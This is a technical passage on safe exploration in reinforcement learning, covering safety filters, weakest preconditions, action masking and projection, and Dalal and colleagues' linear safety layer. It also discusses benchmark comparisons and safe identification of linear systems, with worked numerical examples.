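An action that is safe in expectation can still violate the limit, and how often it does depends on the noise. For the action whose worst expected value was 0.9, with a limit of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 puts the limit ten standard deviations away, so a violation is practically impossible. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit is only one standard deviation away, and the chance of a violation under the worst model is 16 per cent. An action whose expected next value is exactly at the limit is still safe in expectation, but it violates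 the limit half the time.

To get the stronger guarantee, the controller adds a multiple of the noise:

θ·z + ε‖z‖ + kσ ≤ limit.

For a 1 per cent chance of violation, k is 2.33. With noise of 0.1, the worst value becomes 1.13 and the action fails the check. If the 1 per cent must cover all 20 steps, the controller can allow each step a 0.05 per cent chance, which raises k to 3.29. This rule, the union bound, can overstate the total risk because it ignores any overlap between violations at different steps.

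Lu and colleagues' experiments tested only safety in expectation. They consider it sufficient when transitions are nearly deterministic, and find the stronger requirement harder to compute. For a single step, the extra computation is trivial because the noise has the same size under every model. It becomes difficult at the second step, because the first step's noise passes through dynamics that the controller does not know exactly. Their simulated noise was 0.01, so the stronger one-step check would have required an extra margin of only about 0.03, even at k = 3.29.

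### The check as a weakest precondition

The one-step check has a counterpart in computer science, the weakest precondition, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s for reasoning about programs. A weakest precondition turns a requirement on a program's output into a requirement on its input. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. Every such input gives a positive result, and the condition is called "weakest" because no more permissive condition guarantees this.

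For a controller, the program is the model of the dynamics, its input is a state and an action, and its output is the next state. The weakest precondition of action a for the constraint set S is

all states s for which f(s, a) lies in S for every model f in U.

An action passes the one-step check exactly when the current state belongs to the action's weakest precondition. In the first cooling example, where b lay between 0.5 and 1.5, the weakest precondition of cooling level u is x ≤ 27.9 + 0.5u. A controller can use this formula to find the highest temperature from which a given level is certain to work, or all the levels permitted at a given temperature. Full cooling, level 4, is certain to work from temperatures up to 29.9 degrees, and at 29 degrees the permitted levels are those from 2.2 upwards.

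*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, a learning system built on this idea. Each calculation starts from a requirement and produces a condition of the same kind, so SPICE can repeat the calculation to look several steps ahead.

### How SPICE works

SPICE learns its model from scratch, collecting its first data with a random policy and no protection. It then fits a model to the observed transitions, trains the policy in simulation on that model, and returns to the real environment with a safety filter in place. In the experiments, it ran 10 real episodes and 70 simulated ones between model updates.

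The safety filter does three things whenever the policy proposes an action. It first approximates the learned model near the current state and the proposed action by a linear one,

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ,

in which every component of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε. Next it starts from the requirement that all states within the chosen horizon be safe, and works backwards. At each step it replaces the latest state by the formula above, with every error at its most harmful value, until only the current state and the planned actions remain. Finally, it looks for a sequence of actions that meets all the resulting conditions and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. When the conditions are linear, this search is a quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly.

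Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose speed must not exceed 1. Its speed is now 0.9. An acceleration a adds 0.1a to it in each step, plus or minus an error of up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead gives two conditions:

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

The policy proposes a₀ = 1. A one-step check would use only the first condition and reduce the acceleration to 0.9. SPICE returns 0.8, which is correct if the car can coast but not brake (a₁ ≥ 0). After an acceleration of 0.9, the speed could reach 1, and even coasting could then take it to 1.01.

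Some safe regions are more complex. For example, a robot may be safe if it is either far enough to the right or low enough. SPICE divides such a region into pieces with flat sides and solves a quadratic programme for each piece. To limit the number of combinations, it requires the system to stay within one piece for the whole horizon, so it rejects some safe routes that cross between pieces.

Anderson and colleagues prove that if the learned model is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ at every step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. If δ is 1 per cent, the state after five steps is safe with probability at least 95 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the linear approximation is sound and that the filter can always find a suitable sequence of actions.

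They compared SPICE with two other methods on ten simulated control tasks. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits expected cost and has no filter. The other method was SPICE with a different filter, a neural network trained to predict the long-term safety of an action. Two of the tasks produced no violations under any method. These are the violations during training on the other eight:

| Task | CPO | Neural filter | SPICE |
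|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report an average reduction of 89 per cent compared with CPO and 73 per cent compared with the neural filter. The second figure depends heavily on two tasks, mountain car and obstacle. Without them, the average reduction is only about 8 per cent compared with the neural filter, but still about 64 per cent compared with CPO. The neural filter did better than SPICE on three tasks. SPICE earned rewards close to CPO's on most tasks.

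More than a thousand violations on each of three tasks is also far from a guarantee of safety. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the violations come from the linear approximation, which can be badly wrong, and the short horizon, which leaves out dangers further ahead. They used a horizon of five steps. A horizon of one gave poor safety on most tasks because the system easily reached states with no safe action. Very long horizons also increased violations on several tasks, because the model's errors add up with every step until no sequence of actions meets the conditions.

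### Three ways to restrict the agent

Once the controller has determined which actions pass, it can use the result in three ways, which Krasowski and colleagues call masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the cooling room is at 29 degrees, the permitted levels run from 2.2 to 4, and the agent would otherwise choose level 1.

| Method | What happens | Level applied |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can choose only among permitted actions | Its favourite between 2.2 and 4 |
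| Replacement | A fallback or a random permitted action takes the place of a forbidden one | 4 (full cooling), or a random level from 2.2 to 4 |
| Projection | The nearest permitted action takes the place of a forbidden one | 2.2 |

Masking is simple when there are few actions. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the learning algorithm a yes-or-no value for each action at every training step. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) masks a simulated aircraft's commands in the same way. A command is allowed only if it passes a one-step check and leads to a state from which the aircraft can continue safely.

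Masking requires one check per action, so a cooling system with ten million combinations of settings would need ten million checks per decision. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the agent's whole range of actions to fit the permitted range. Their version works only if the two ranges are boxes with the same centre, so it does not apply even to the cooling example, where the centres are 2 and 3.1.

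Replacement needs the least computation, because the controller checks one action and, if that action fails, uses a fallback prepared in advance. Projection changes the agent's choice as little as possible, but it requires solving an optimisation problem unless the limits are simple enough for a direct formula. Small numerical errors can also leave the solver without a solution, so projection needs a fallback too.

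Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Their checks required the next state to lie in an invariant set, where a permitted action always exists. None of the methods caused a violation, but the unprotected agents kept violating the limits even after their learning had settled. On the quadrotor, the harder task, the method that replaced unsafe actions with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least often.

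Replacement looks like a sensible default, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as often the easiest of the three methods to implement. But the ranking is uncertain because it rests on only two small tasks, and especially because the masking method for continuous actions was new and crude. Projection remains attractive when engineers already have a suitable optimisation problem, as in SPICE.

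Another drawback of projection is that it always picks an action on the edge of what is permitted. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few permitted actions in the next step. In the cooling room it can leave none. If b is really 0.5 and the disturbance is at its worst, level 2.2 takes the room from 29 to exactly 30 degrees. From there even full cooling could lead to 30.1, so no action passes the check. Full cooling from the start would have kept the room at 29.1.

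### When no action passes

A controller must still act when every action fails the check. It can use a fixed fallback, such as the nominal safe action. Lu and colleagues assume that this action will eventually bring the system back from ordinary unsafe states, but their assumption allows safety violations before it does. SPICE also switches to a simple backup controller when its conditions have no solution, and Anderson and colleagues concede that this controller cannot always keep the system safe.

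Another option is to take the least dangerous action. The filter of Brorholt and colleagues normally permits an action if its worst-case chance of a violation over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. When no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. The filter used this exception most of the time at the start of training, because it had no data and every action looked unsafe. In four of the five simulated environments, the exception usually became rare after one or two updates of the model. In the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid another whose altitude changed at random, the filter kept using the exception for most decisions, and the final policies were unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes.

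Brorholt and colleagues also found that a cautious filter can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the filter less cautious. The filter treats an untried action much like one that trials have shown to be dangerous. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the filter on the 5 per cent of steps when it explores at random, which helps it learn but leaves those steps unprotected.

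Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both compromises by giving the agent an emergency stop. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the safety cost of each action instead of predicting the next state, but the check has the same form. An action passes if

estimated cost + uncertainty ≤ current limit.

After every step, MASE computes the permitted actions in the new state. If there are none, it stops the episode before the agent can act and returns the system to its starting state. It then penalises the action that led there, by an amount

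c / (smallest uncertainty among the actions in the new state),

where c is a constant. If c is 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100. The reason is that early stops are often false alarms, caused by ignorance and not by danger, and a heavy penalty would teach the agent to avoid states that are in fact safe. As the estimates improve, MASE goes back and revises the penalties it has stored.

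If the uncertainty bounds are valid with probability at least 1 − δ, MASE commits no violation with at least that probability, because every action either passes the check or is replaced by a stop that is safe by assumption. Wachi and colleagues also prove that, despite the stops, the best policy under the penalties is the best safe policy if some best policy stays within the limits by a margin, the uncertainty everywhere falls to half that margin, and c is large enough.

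In tests on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. MASE kept within the safety limit in every episode, while four other algorithms exceeded it, three of them repeatedly. Its final rewards were lower than theirs. In a further comparison, an algorithm that ended each episode after a violation, rather than before one as MASE does, learned at a similar rate but violated the limit in most episodes.

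The limit in these tests was much looser than a requirement that every step be safe. Each unsafe step had a safety cost of 1, and the discounted total for an episode could not exceed 20. Since no step can add more than 1, every action passes the check until the remaining allowance falls below 1. The results therefore show that MASE can keep the total within a limit, but they don't show that it can avoid hazards altogether.

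MASE also relied heavily on its stops. It stopped in 154 of 500 episodes with the simpler robot and in 397 of 500 with a car-like one. In the last 100 episodes, it still stopped in 24 and 46, respectively. A simulator resets easily, but a real stop may require a person to fetch the robot, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Wachi and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest that future agents could learn to return to the start by themselves.

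*RECREG* (2026) takes a related approach, training a second policy solely for safety alongside the one that pursues the reward. When the filter rejects an action, the second policy supplies the substitute. Which actions the filter permits also depends on how well this policy can keep the system safe, so the filter can permit more as the policy improves. Until the policy has learned enough, its substitutes and the filter's screening are both unreliable, so the agent still needs some other protection in its earliest trials.

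## Correcting actions with a learned linear model

Replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one usually requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal and colleagues reduced that problem to a few arithmetic operations. Their safety layer sits between the agent's policy and the system it controls. It predicts how a proposed action will change each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. If a prediction exceeds its limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back within the limit.

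### A model that is linear in the action

The layer needs no model of the whole system, only of the measured quantities that have limits, which the paper calls safety signals. If c(s) is the value of a signal in state s, the model predicts its value in the next state s′ as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Here a is the action, a list of control values, and g(s) is a list of the same length that gives the effect of one unit of each control on the signal. A small neural network computes g(s) from the state, so an action's effect can vary from state to state in complicated ways. Within any one state, though, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

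Training minimises the network's squared prediction error over a set of recorded transitions. Dalal and colleagues wanted the method to work with the logs that industrial plants already keep, in which a mixture of human operators and software chose the actions by a rule nobody can describe. To imitate such logs, they recorded 1,000 episodes per task in which a simulated object started in a random place and took random actions. A network with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough. They trained one network for each signal before the agent began to learn, then left it fixed because further training brought no benefit.

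When the researchers picked one random action per episode and repeated it, the model's prediction errors fell but the safety layer worked less well. A plausible reason is that, as in the cooling room, repeating one action reveals little about the effects of others.

Another flaw is that the formula always predicts no change when every control is at zero. In the cooling room, the servers add 2 degrees per step whatever the controller does. Suppose each unit of cooling removes 1 degree, there are no disturbances, and the training data contain cooling levels spread evenly from 0 to 4. The best-fitting g is then −0.25, which mixes the warming with the effect of the cooling. At 29 degrees, the model predicts that the room will stay at 29 without any cooling, so the layer allows zero cooling and the room reaches 31. Adding a second learned term for the change that happens without any action would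 fix this.

### The nearest action that meets the limit

Let p be the action that the policy proposes and C the limit on the signal. If c + g·p is at most C, the layer leaves the action alone. Otherwise it needs the closest action whose prediction equals C. With two controls, the actions that meet this condition form a straight line, and with more controls they form a flat surface. The shortest path from p to that line or surface meets it at a right angle, which is the direction of g. The answer therefore has the form

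a = p − λg,

and substituting this into c + g·a = C gives the multiplier

λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g).

The top of the fraction is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, g is (0.1, 0.05) and the policy outputs the action (1, 0.5). The predicted change is 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the predicted signal is 0.975, which is 0.075 over the limit. Since g·g is 0.0125, λ is 0.075/0.0125 = 6. The corrected action is (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.4, 0.2), which gives a predicted signal of 0.85 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.9, equal to the limit.

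This formula does not limit the size of the corrected action. If g is ten times smaller, (0.01, 0.005), the signal has already reached 0.95 and the policy proposes (0, 0), then λ is 400 and the corrected action is (−4, −2). If each control only ranges from −1 to 1, the strongest available action lowers the signal by 0.015, which leaves it well above the limit.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a neural network that took both the state and the action as inputs, which can represent nonlinear effects of the action. It corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required gradient descent, with step sizes and a penalty weight for every signal to tune, and the search could end at an action that was only locally optimal. The linear model gives the best correction directly, provided that only one limit requires the action to be corrected.

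### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

The researchers tested the layer with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, on the four simulated tasks in which penalties near the walls had failed to prevent violations. In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball must stay inside an interval of length 1 in Ball-1D and a cube with sides of length 1 in Ball-3D. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target, between two parallel walls in one task and inside a diamond formed by four walls in the other. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise.

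The researchers compared the layer with plain DDPG and with DDPG using the best penalty strip for each task, chosen from widths between 0.08 and 0.23. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended at a wall. No evaluation episode did in any of the 40 runs with the layer, ten per task. Episodes with plain DDPG and the penalised version often ended at a wall.

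The layer also made learning faster. Plain DDPG reached a reasonable reward in Ball-1D, but only its better runs did so in Ball-3D. The agents with the layer earned the highest rewards in both tasks and reached them much sooner. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

Part of this success came from buffers. The layer began correcting when the ball came within 0.1 of a wall or the spaceship within 0.05, but only touching the wall counted as a violation. If a prediction was wrong or the ship coasted further than expected, the ball or ship could therefore cross the layer's limit and still have time to turn back. The Ball buffers took up 20 per cent of the interval and almost half of the cube. They probably reduced reward very little, because the targets always appeared at least 0.2 from every wall. A similar buffer would reduce performance more in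 a plant that runs most efficiently close to its temperature limit.

Ending each episode at a violation also favoured the layer. A spaceship without it kept hitting a wall and starting again far from the target, so it rarely received a reward to learn from. With the layer, the ship could keep exploring until it found the target. The advantage in learning speed would probably be smaller if ships could bounce off a wall and carry on. Dalal and colleagues defend ending episodes this way as realistic, since many industrial systems have a cautious backup controller that takes over when a limit is near. In those systems, the layer would save money by making takeovers rarer.

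The count of zero excludes the 1,000 random-action episodes used to train the model, which could also end at a wall. A plant with suitable logs could train the model without running these episodes, but a new robot would still need them.

### No allowance for model error

The paper proves that the corrected action is the nearest one whose predicted signal meets the limit, but not that the real signal will meet it. The layer uses a single fitted g with no uncertainty set around it, and every correction puts the prediction exactly on the limit, so the real signal exceeds the limit whenever the prediction is too low. In the numerical example, if the first control's true effect is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the corrected action takes the signal to 0.92. A worst-case check over every g within 0.05 of the fitted one would have reduced the action to about (0.28, 0.14).

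The absence of violations has therefore been shown only for four tasks, in which the buffers were large enough to absorb the errors. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the result holds for another system.

### Tests on harder tasks

Early tests by other researchers on small systems were mostly favourable. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, combined the layer with the learning algorithm PPO to balance a pole on a cart that had to stay within a certain stretch of track. The layer led to fewer violations than plain PPO or a penalty near the limits, without slowing learning, but it needed careful tuning, especially of the buffer. In a similar test from *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated control tasks, the layer kept the cart within its limits after training about as well as two methods that began with an inaccurate physical model, but it needed far more data. The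 same researchers also tested the layer on a simulated quadrotor following a path that went outside the permitted area. The layer reduced violations, but it was hard to combine good tracking with full compliance.

Larger comparisons were less kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, ran the layer five times on each of six tasks. These are the shares of time steps with a violation after training:

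| Task | No safety method | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Cart-pole with limits on the pole's angle and rotation | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Quadrotor confined to a rectangle | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Navigation among hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The layer never eliminated violations, and it made almost no difference among the hazards. During training, the quadrotor broke its limits in 39 per cent of steps with the layer and 42 per cent without it. The same paper introduces a method that trains the policy with a penalty and then makes up to 20 small adjustments to each action to lower its predicted long-term cost. This method did much better after training, with violations in 0.6 per cent of steps on the speed-limit task and 0.2 per cent on the quadrotor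 task.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's poor results to errors in the linear approximation and to the one-step horizon, which misses dangers that inertia makes unavoidable several steps before they occur. But their set-up was harder for the layer than the original one. The distance to a wall shrinks gradually and gives warning, whereas their safety signal stayed at 0 until a violation and then jumped to 1, so the model had no slope to learn. They also trained the model alongside the policy and left actions uncorrected for the first fifth of training. The results are a fair test of the layer as a general-purpose tool, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a plant with good logs and gradual signals.

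*GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, gives a clearer picture of where the linear model fails. Nine simulated robots had to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazardous areas. The researchers trained them with the algorithm TRPO, with and without the layer, and measured the average safety cost per episode after training:

| Robot | Controls | TRPO alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
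| Point | 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Arm with three joints | 3 | 23.9 | 0.5 |
| Drone | 4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 5 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Arm with six joints | 6 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 8.0 | 46.0 |
| Walker (two legs) | 10 | 9.8 | 12.7 |

The layer helped every robot with up to four controls and was useless or harmful for nearly all the others. The benchmark's designers attribute the Ant's result to highly nonlinear dynamics, which make the linear approximation inaccurate. A torque at one of its knees moves the body mainly through a foot's contact with the ground, so the same torque can have quite different effects from one moment to the next. Each robot had only two runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but the Ant's cost also rose sharply in two other tasks, pushing a ball and chasing moving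 targets.

Rewards fell for all nine robots. The three-joint arm's reward dropped from 19.9 to 4.2, so its cost may be low partly because the arm achieved less. A Lagrangian method, which keeps adjusting the penalty for violations during training, lowered the cost for all nine robots and beat the layer on seven, though it did not reach zero either.

Testing candidate actions directly avoids the linear approximation. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a black-box model of the dynamics to check whether a given action would be safe. If the proposed action is unsafe, the algorithm tries actions progressively further from it until it finds a safe one, then repeatedly halves the gap to locate the boundary. This works for nonlinear effects, but it requires a simulator or similar model that can evaluate many actions before the real system takes one.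 The paper's safety proof also assumes that at most one obstacle is close enough to matter at any time.

### Several limits at once

The layer's formula relies on a similar assumption, that only one signal needs correcting at a time. When there are several signals, it calculates a multiplier for each but applies only the correction for the signal with the largest multiplier. Suppose signals A and B are both at 0.85 with a limit of 0.9. One control raises A by 0.1 per unit, the other raises B by 0.1 per unit, and the policy proposes (1, 0.8). The multipliers are 5 for A and 3 for B, so the layer corrects only for A and returns (0.5, 0.8). The prediction for B is still 0.93, which is over the limit. The correct action is (0.5, 0.5). Applying both corrections would give that action here, but only because each control affects a single signal. When controls affect several signals, a correction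 for one can push another over its limit.

Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent avoiding walls usually has only one nearest wall, and they observed no problems in corners. For other systems, they suggest merging signals, for example by replacing the distances to two walls with the smaller distance. This worked about as well as separate signals in Ball-1D, but they left merging more than a few signals to future work. A controller can also use a general solver for quadratic programmes, or try every combination of limits that might determine the answer.

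*Safety Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO; Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a solver because it predicts the safety signal 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 steps ahead. Each prediction assumes that the agent follows its current policy after the first action. The prediction is linear in that action and includes a term for how the signal would change without any action, which the original layer lacks. The solver looks for the nearest action that satisfies all five limits. If there is none, SGPO drops the most distant prediction and tries again, because nearer dangers are more urgent. During training, an extra term in the objective also moves the policy towards the corrected actions.

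They tested SGPO on three simulated robots from Safety Gym and on a simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles. The requirement was a low average cost, so occasional violations were acceptable. The table gives the number of training steps each method took to meet this requirement. Recovery RL trains a separate policy to rescue the robot from danger. CPO has no filter and was also a baseline for SPICE.

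| Robot | SGPO | Recovery RL | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 730,000 | Never |
| Car | 30,000 | 730,000 | Never |
| Doggo (four legs) | 120,000 | Never | Never |
| Jackal | 500,000 | 750,000 | Never |

After every 400,000 simulated steps, the researchers ran ten episodes on a real Jackal, and SGPO met the requirement from the first test onward. These results are evidence that the trained policy transfers to a real robot, but not that exploration on one would be safe, since the learning took place in simulation.

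In further runs with the point robot, adding predictions for later steps reduced violations and hardly affected the score. Kim and colleagues also tried a version with only the one-step prediction and without the extra training term. They equate this version with the layer of Dalal and colleagues. It still violated the constraint at the end of training, and they conclude that the extra term is critical for accurate predictions. The version doesn't exactly match Dalal and colleagues' method, though, because SGPO keeps retraining its model and updates its policy with CPO instead of DDPG.

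*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, September 2026) instead tries every combination of limits. Its layer corrects the three torques that rotate a quadrotor. Limits of 60 degrees on roll and pitch, in both directions, give four linear conditions on the torques. A fifth condition requires a Lyapunov function, a single number that combines the quadrotor's tilt error and rotation, to shrink at a minimum rate.

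With three torques, at most three independent conditions out of the five can determine the answer. That leaves 26 combinations: no condition, five single conditions, ten pairs and ten triples. For each combination, the layer solves a small set of equations and discards the result if it breaks any condition or has a negative multiplier. It then chooses the remaining result nearest to the proposed torques. The calculations can run in parallel, which matters because training used 4,096 simulated quadrotors at a time. Unlike the original safety layer, CALOS gets its coefficients from known equations of motion, so it avoids errors from learning them but needs an accurate physical model.

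In simulation, the exact version of CALOS followed its training path without violations and with an average sideways error of 0.069 metres, compared with 0.157 for plain PPO. On a circle neither had seen in training, the errors were 0.042 and 0.165 metres. The policy was about as accurate with the layer switched off.

The layer did much worse when the quadrotor started far from its path, which had never happened in training. Roll reached 99.9 degrees despite the 60-degree limit, and violations lasted up to nine steps in a row. Cesareo and colleagues report roll violations in 3,069 episodes with exact CALOS, 4,096 with plain PPO, and 1,122 with a simpler layer that enforces the four tilt limits without the Lyapunov condition. These counts exceed the 200 test episodes the paper describes, and may instead come from the 4,096 parallel simulations.

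The paper also reports that the exact solver found a torque meeting all five conditions at every step. Violations could still occur because the conditions apply to the predicted tilt, and the optimisation does not limit the size of the torque. The solver may have chosen more torque than the motors could produce, much as the linear formula gave an action of (−4, −2) for controls that stop at −1. Errors in the linear prediction, which tend to grow when a quadrotor rotates fast, could also have contributed.

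## How safe trials make further trials safe

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues keeps its model fixed while the agent learns. A controller that instead updates its uncertainty set after every trial can come to permit more trials, as the cooling controller did when one safe trial made lower cooling levels permissible. Under set membership, new data never add models to the uncertainty set, so the set of trials that pass the check can grow but never shrink.

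This loop can also stall, either because no trial passes the check or because the trials that pass provide no new information. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2020), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories*, worked out exactly when this happens in a linear system without noise. They later extended the theory in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023).

The learner mainly chooses starting states rather than actions. In each trial, it puts the system in a state, lets it run by itself or under a fixed policy, and records what happens. Similarly, an engineer testing a walking robot might choose the posture and speed at which to release it. The 2023 paper also covers systems in which the learner chooses both a starting state and an action.

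### One-step safe learning

The state is a list of n numbers, and an unknown matrix A turns each state x into the next state Ax. The learner knows the constraint set S, which consists of linear limits on the state, and an initial uncertainty set U₀, which consists of linear limits on the coefficients of A. It observes next states exactly. After k trials, in which starting states x₁, …, xₖ led to y₁, …, yₖ, the uncertainty set is

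Uₖ = all A in U₀ for which Axⱼ = yⱼ in every trial j.

One-step safe learning is possible if the learner can choose starting states one after another until, after a finite number of trials, only the true matrix remains in the uncertainty set. Each starting state x must lie in S, and so must Ax for every matrix A still in the uncertainty set when x is chosen.

An example from the 2023 paper has two quantities, v and w, which must both stay between 1 and 3. They change according to

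next v = p·v + q·w

next w = r·v + s·w.

The learner's bounds put p and s between 1 and 2, and q and r between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the next v is 2v + w and the next w is v + 2w. Neither may exceed 3, and since v and w are at least 1, the only safe start is v = 1, w = 1. From v = 2, w = 1, for example, v could reach 5.

The trial from (1, 1) leads to (1, 2), so p + q = 1 and r + s = 2. The known ranges allow the first equation only if p = 1 and q = 0, but r could still be anything from 0 to 1. The start (2, 1) is now safe, because v will stay at 2 and w will end up between 2 and 3. The learner tries it and observes (2, 3), which means that r = 1 and s = 1, so all four coefficients are known after two trials.

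A learner that had to choose all its trials in advance would have failed here, because only (1, 1) was safe at the start and repeating it would have revealed nothing more. Whether safe learning is possible can therefore depend on using data as they arrive.

### From infinitely many matrices to a linear programme

Starting the system in a given state has a cost, and before each trial the learner looks for the safe starting state with the lowest cost. That state must be safe under infinitely many matrices. Ahmadi and colleagues turn this search into a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly.

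Suppose one limit on the state is h·x ≤ b. For a starting state x, the worst case is the largest value of h·Ax over all remaining matrices A. If x is fixed, finding this value is a linear programme whose unknowns are the coefficients of A. The problem is harder when the learner also varies x, because Ax is not linear in x and A together.

Taking the dual removes the product. Every linear maximisation problem has a dual, which is a minimisation problem with the same best value whenever the original's best value is finite. Here the dual's unknowns are multipliers, one for each known fact about A. Adding up the facts, weighted by their multipliers, gives an upper limit on h·Ax, and the lowest such limit equals the worst case.

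The second trial of the example shows how this works. For the start (2, 1), the next w is 2r + s. The learner knows that r + s = 2 from the first trial and that r ≤ 1 from the beginning. Adding the two facts, each with a multiplier of 1, gives

2r + s = (r + s) + r ≤ 2 + 1 = 3.

This one line proves that w stays within its limit under every remaining matrix, without a search for the worst one.

The learner therefore needs only to find a start and a set of multipliers that together prove the start safe. Suppose that the initial knowledge consists of inequalities, the j-th of which limits the sum of A's coefficients, weighted by a matrix Vⱼ, to at most vⱼ. If μⱼ are the multipliers for this knowledge and the vectors ηₗ are those for the trials, the conditions are

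Σ yₗ·ηₗ + Σ μⱼvⱼ ≤ b

xhᵀ = Σ xₗηₗᵀ + Σ μⱼVⱼᵀ, with every μⱼ ≥ 0.

The first line keeps the proven upper limit at or below b, and the second ensures that the combined facts add up to h·Ax. Both are linear in x and the multipliers because the earlier starts xₗ and results yₗ are now fixed numbers. With one set of multipliers for each limit in S, the programme describes the safe starting states exactly.

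The method can also handle disturbances of known maximum size. Each observation then gives a range instead of an exact equation, and the worst case also includes the disturbance in the next step. The safe starts can still be described exactly, but the learner generally can no longer determine the matrix exactly.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the largest and smallest value that each coefficient of A can still take. If the two agree for every coefficient, stop, because only one matrix remains.
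2. Solve the linear programme to find the cheapest safe starting state.
3. Check whether this state is a linear combination of earlier starting states. If it is, the learner can already predict the result, so it mixes in a small amount of a safe state that is not such a combination. If there is no such safe state, stop and report that safe learning is impossible.
4. Run the trial and add its result to the data.

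The mixture in step 3 is always safe because the system and the limits are linear, so every state on the straight line between two safe starts is also a safe start. Mixing in a small amount keeps the cost low, but too small an amount makes the final calculation numerically unstable. After n trials from linearly independent starts, the learner puts the starts into the columns of a matrix X and the results into the columns of a matrix Y, and computes A = YX⁻¹.

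Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this algorithm either identifies an n-dimensional system in at most n trials or correctly reports that one-step safe learning is impossible. If the true matrix lies in the interior of the initial uncertainty set, any method needs at least n trials even without a safety requirement, so requiring safety doesn't increase the number of trials needed when safe learning is possible.

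The first half of the theorem follows because n independent trials determine a linear system. For the second half, suppose the algorithm has stopped in step 3 with several matrices left. Every start that is now safe is a linear combination of starts already tried, so all the remaining matrices predict the same result for it.

No other series of trials would have succeeded either. The first start in any such series was safe before any data came in, so it is still safe now, and the existing data already determine its result. That trial could not have excluded any of the remaining matrices, so the second start must also be safe under all of them. The same reasoning applies to the second start and to every later one. Choosing the cheapest trial first therefore never makes learning impossible.

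In many problems, the algorithm never has to give up. If the zero state lies inside S with some room on every side, and the initial knowledge bounds every coefficient, then all sufficiently small starting states are safe. For example, if a single variable must stay between −1 and 1 and its coefficient is between −4 and 4, starting at either 0.25 or 0.001 is safe and reveals the coefficient exactly.

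That equivalence depends on perfect measurements. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the largest safe start is 0.225, and a trial from there leaves the coefficient uncertain by about 0.44 in each direction. A start at 0.001 would reveal nothing, because the disturbance could be 25 times the coefficient's largest possible effect. A real plant will usually need many more than n trials.

### Choosing actions as well as states

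In the extension to controlled systems, the next state is Ax + Bu, where u is a list of control values and both matrices are unknown. The learner chooses the starting state and the action together. Ahmadi and colleagues treat x and u as one longer list, so the same linear programme and algorithm apply. If safe learning is possible, it takes at most one trial for each state variable plus one for each control. A cooling system the size of the one Lu and colleagues simulated, with five state variables and two controls, would need at most seven trials without noise.

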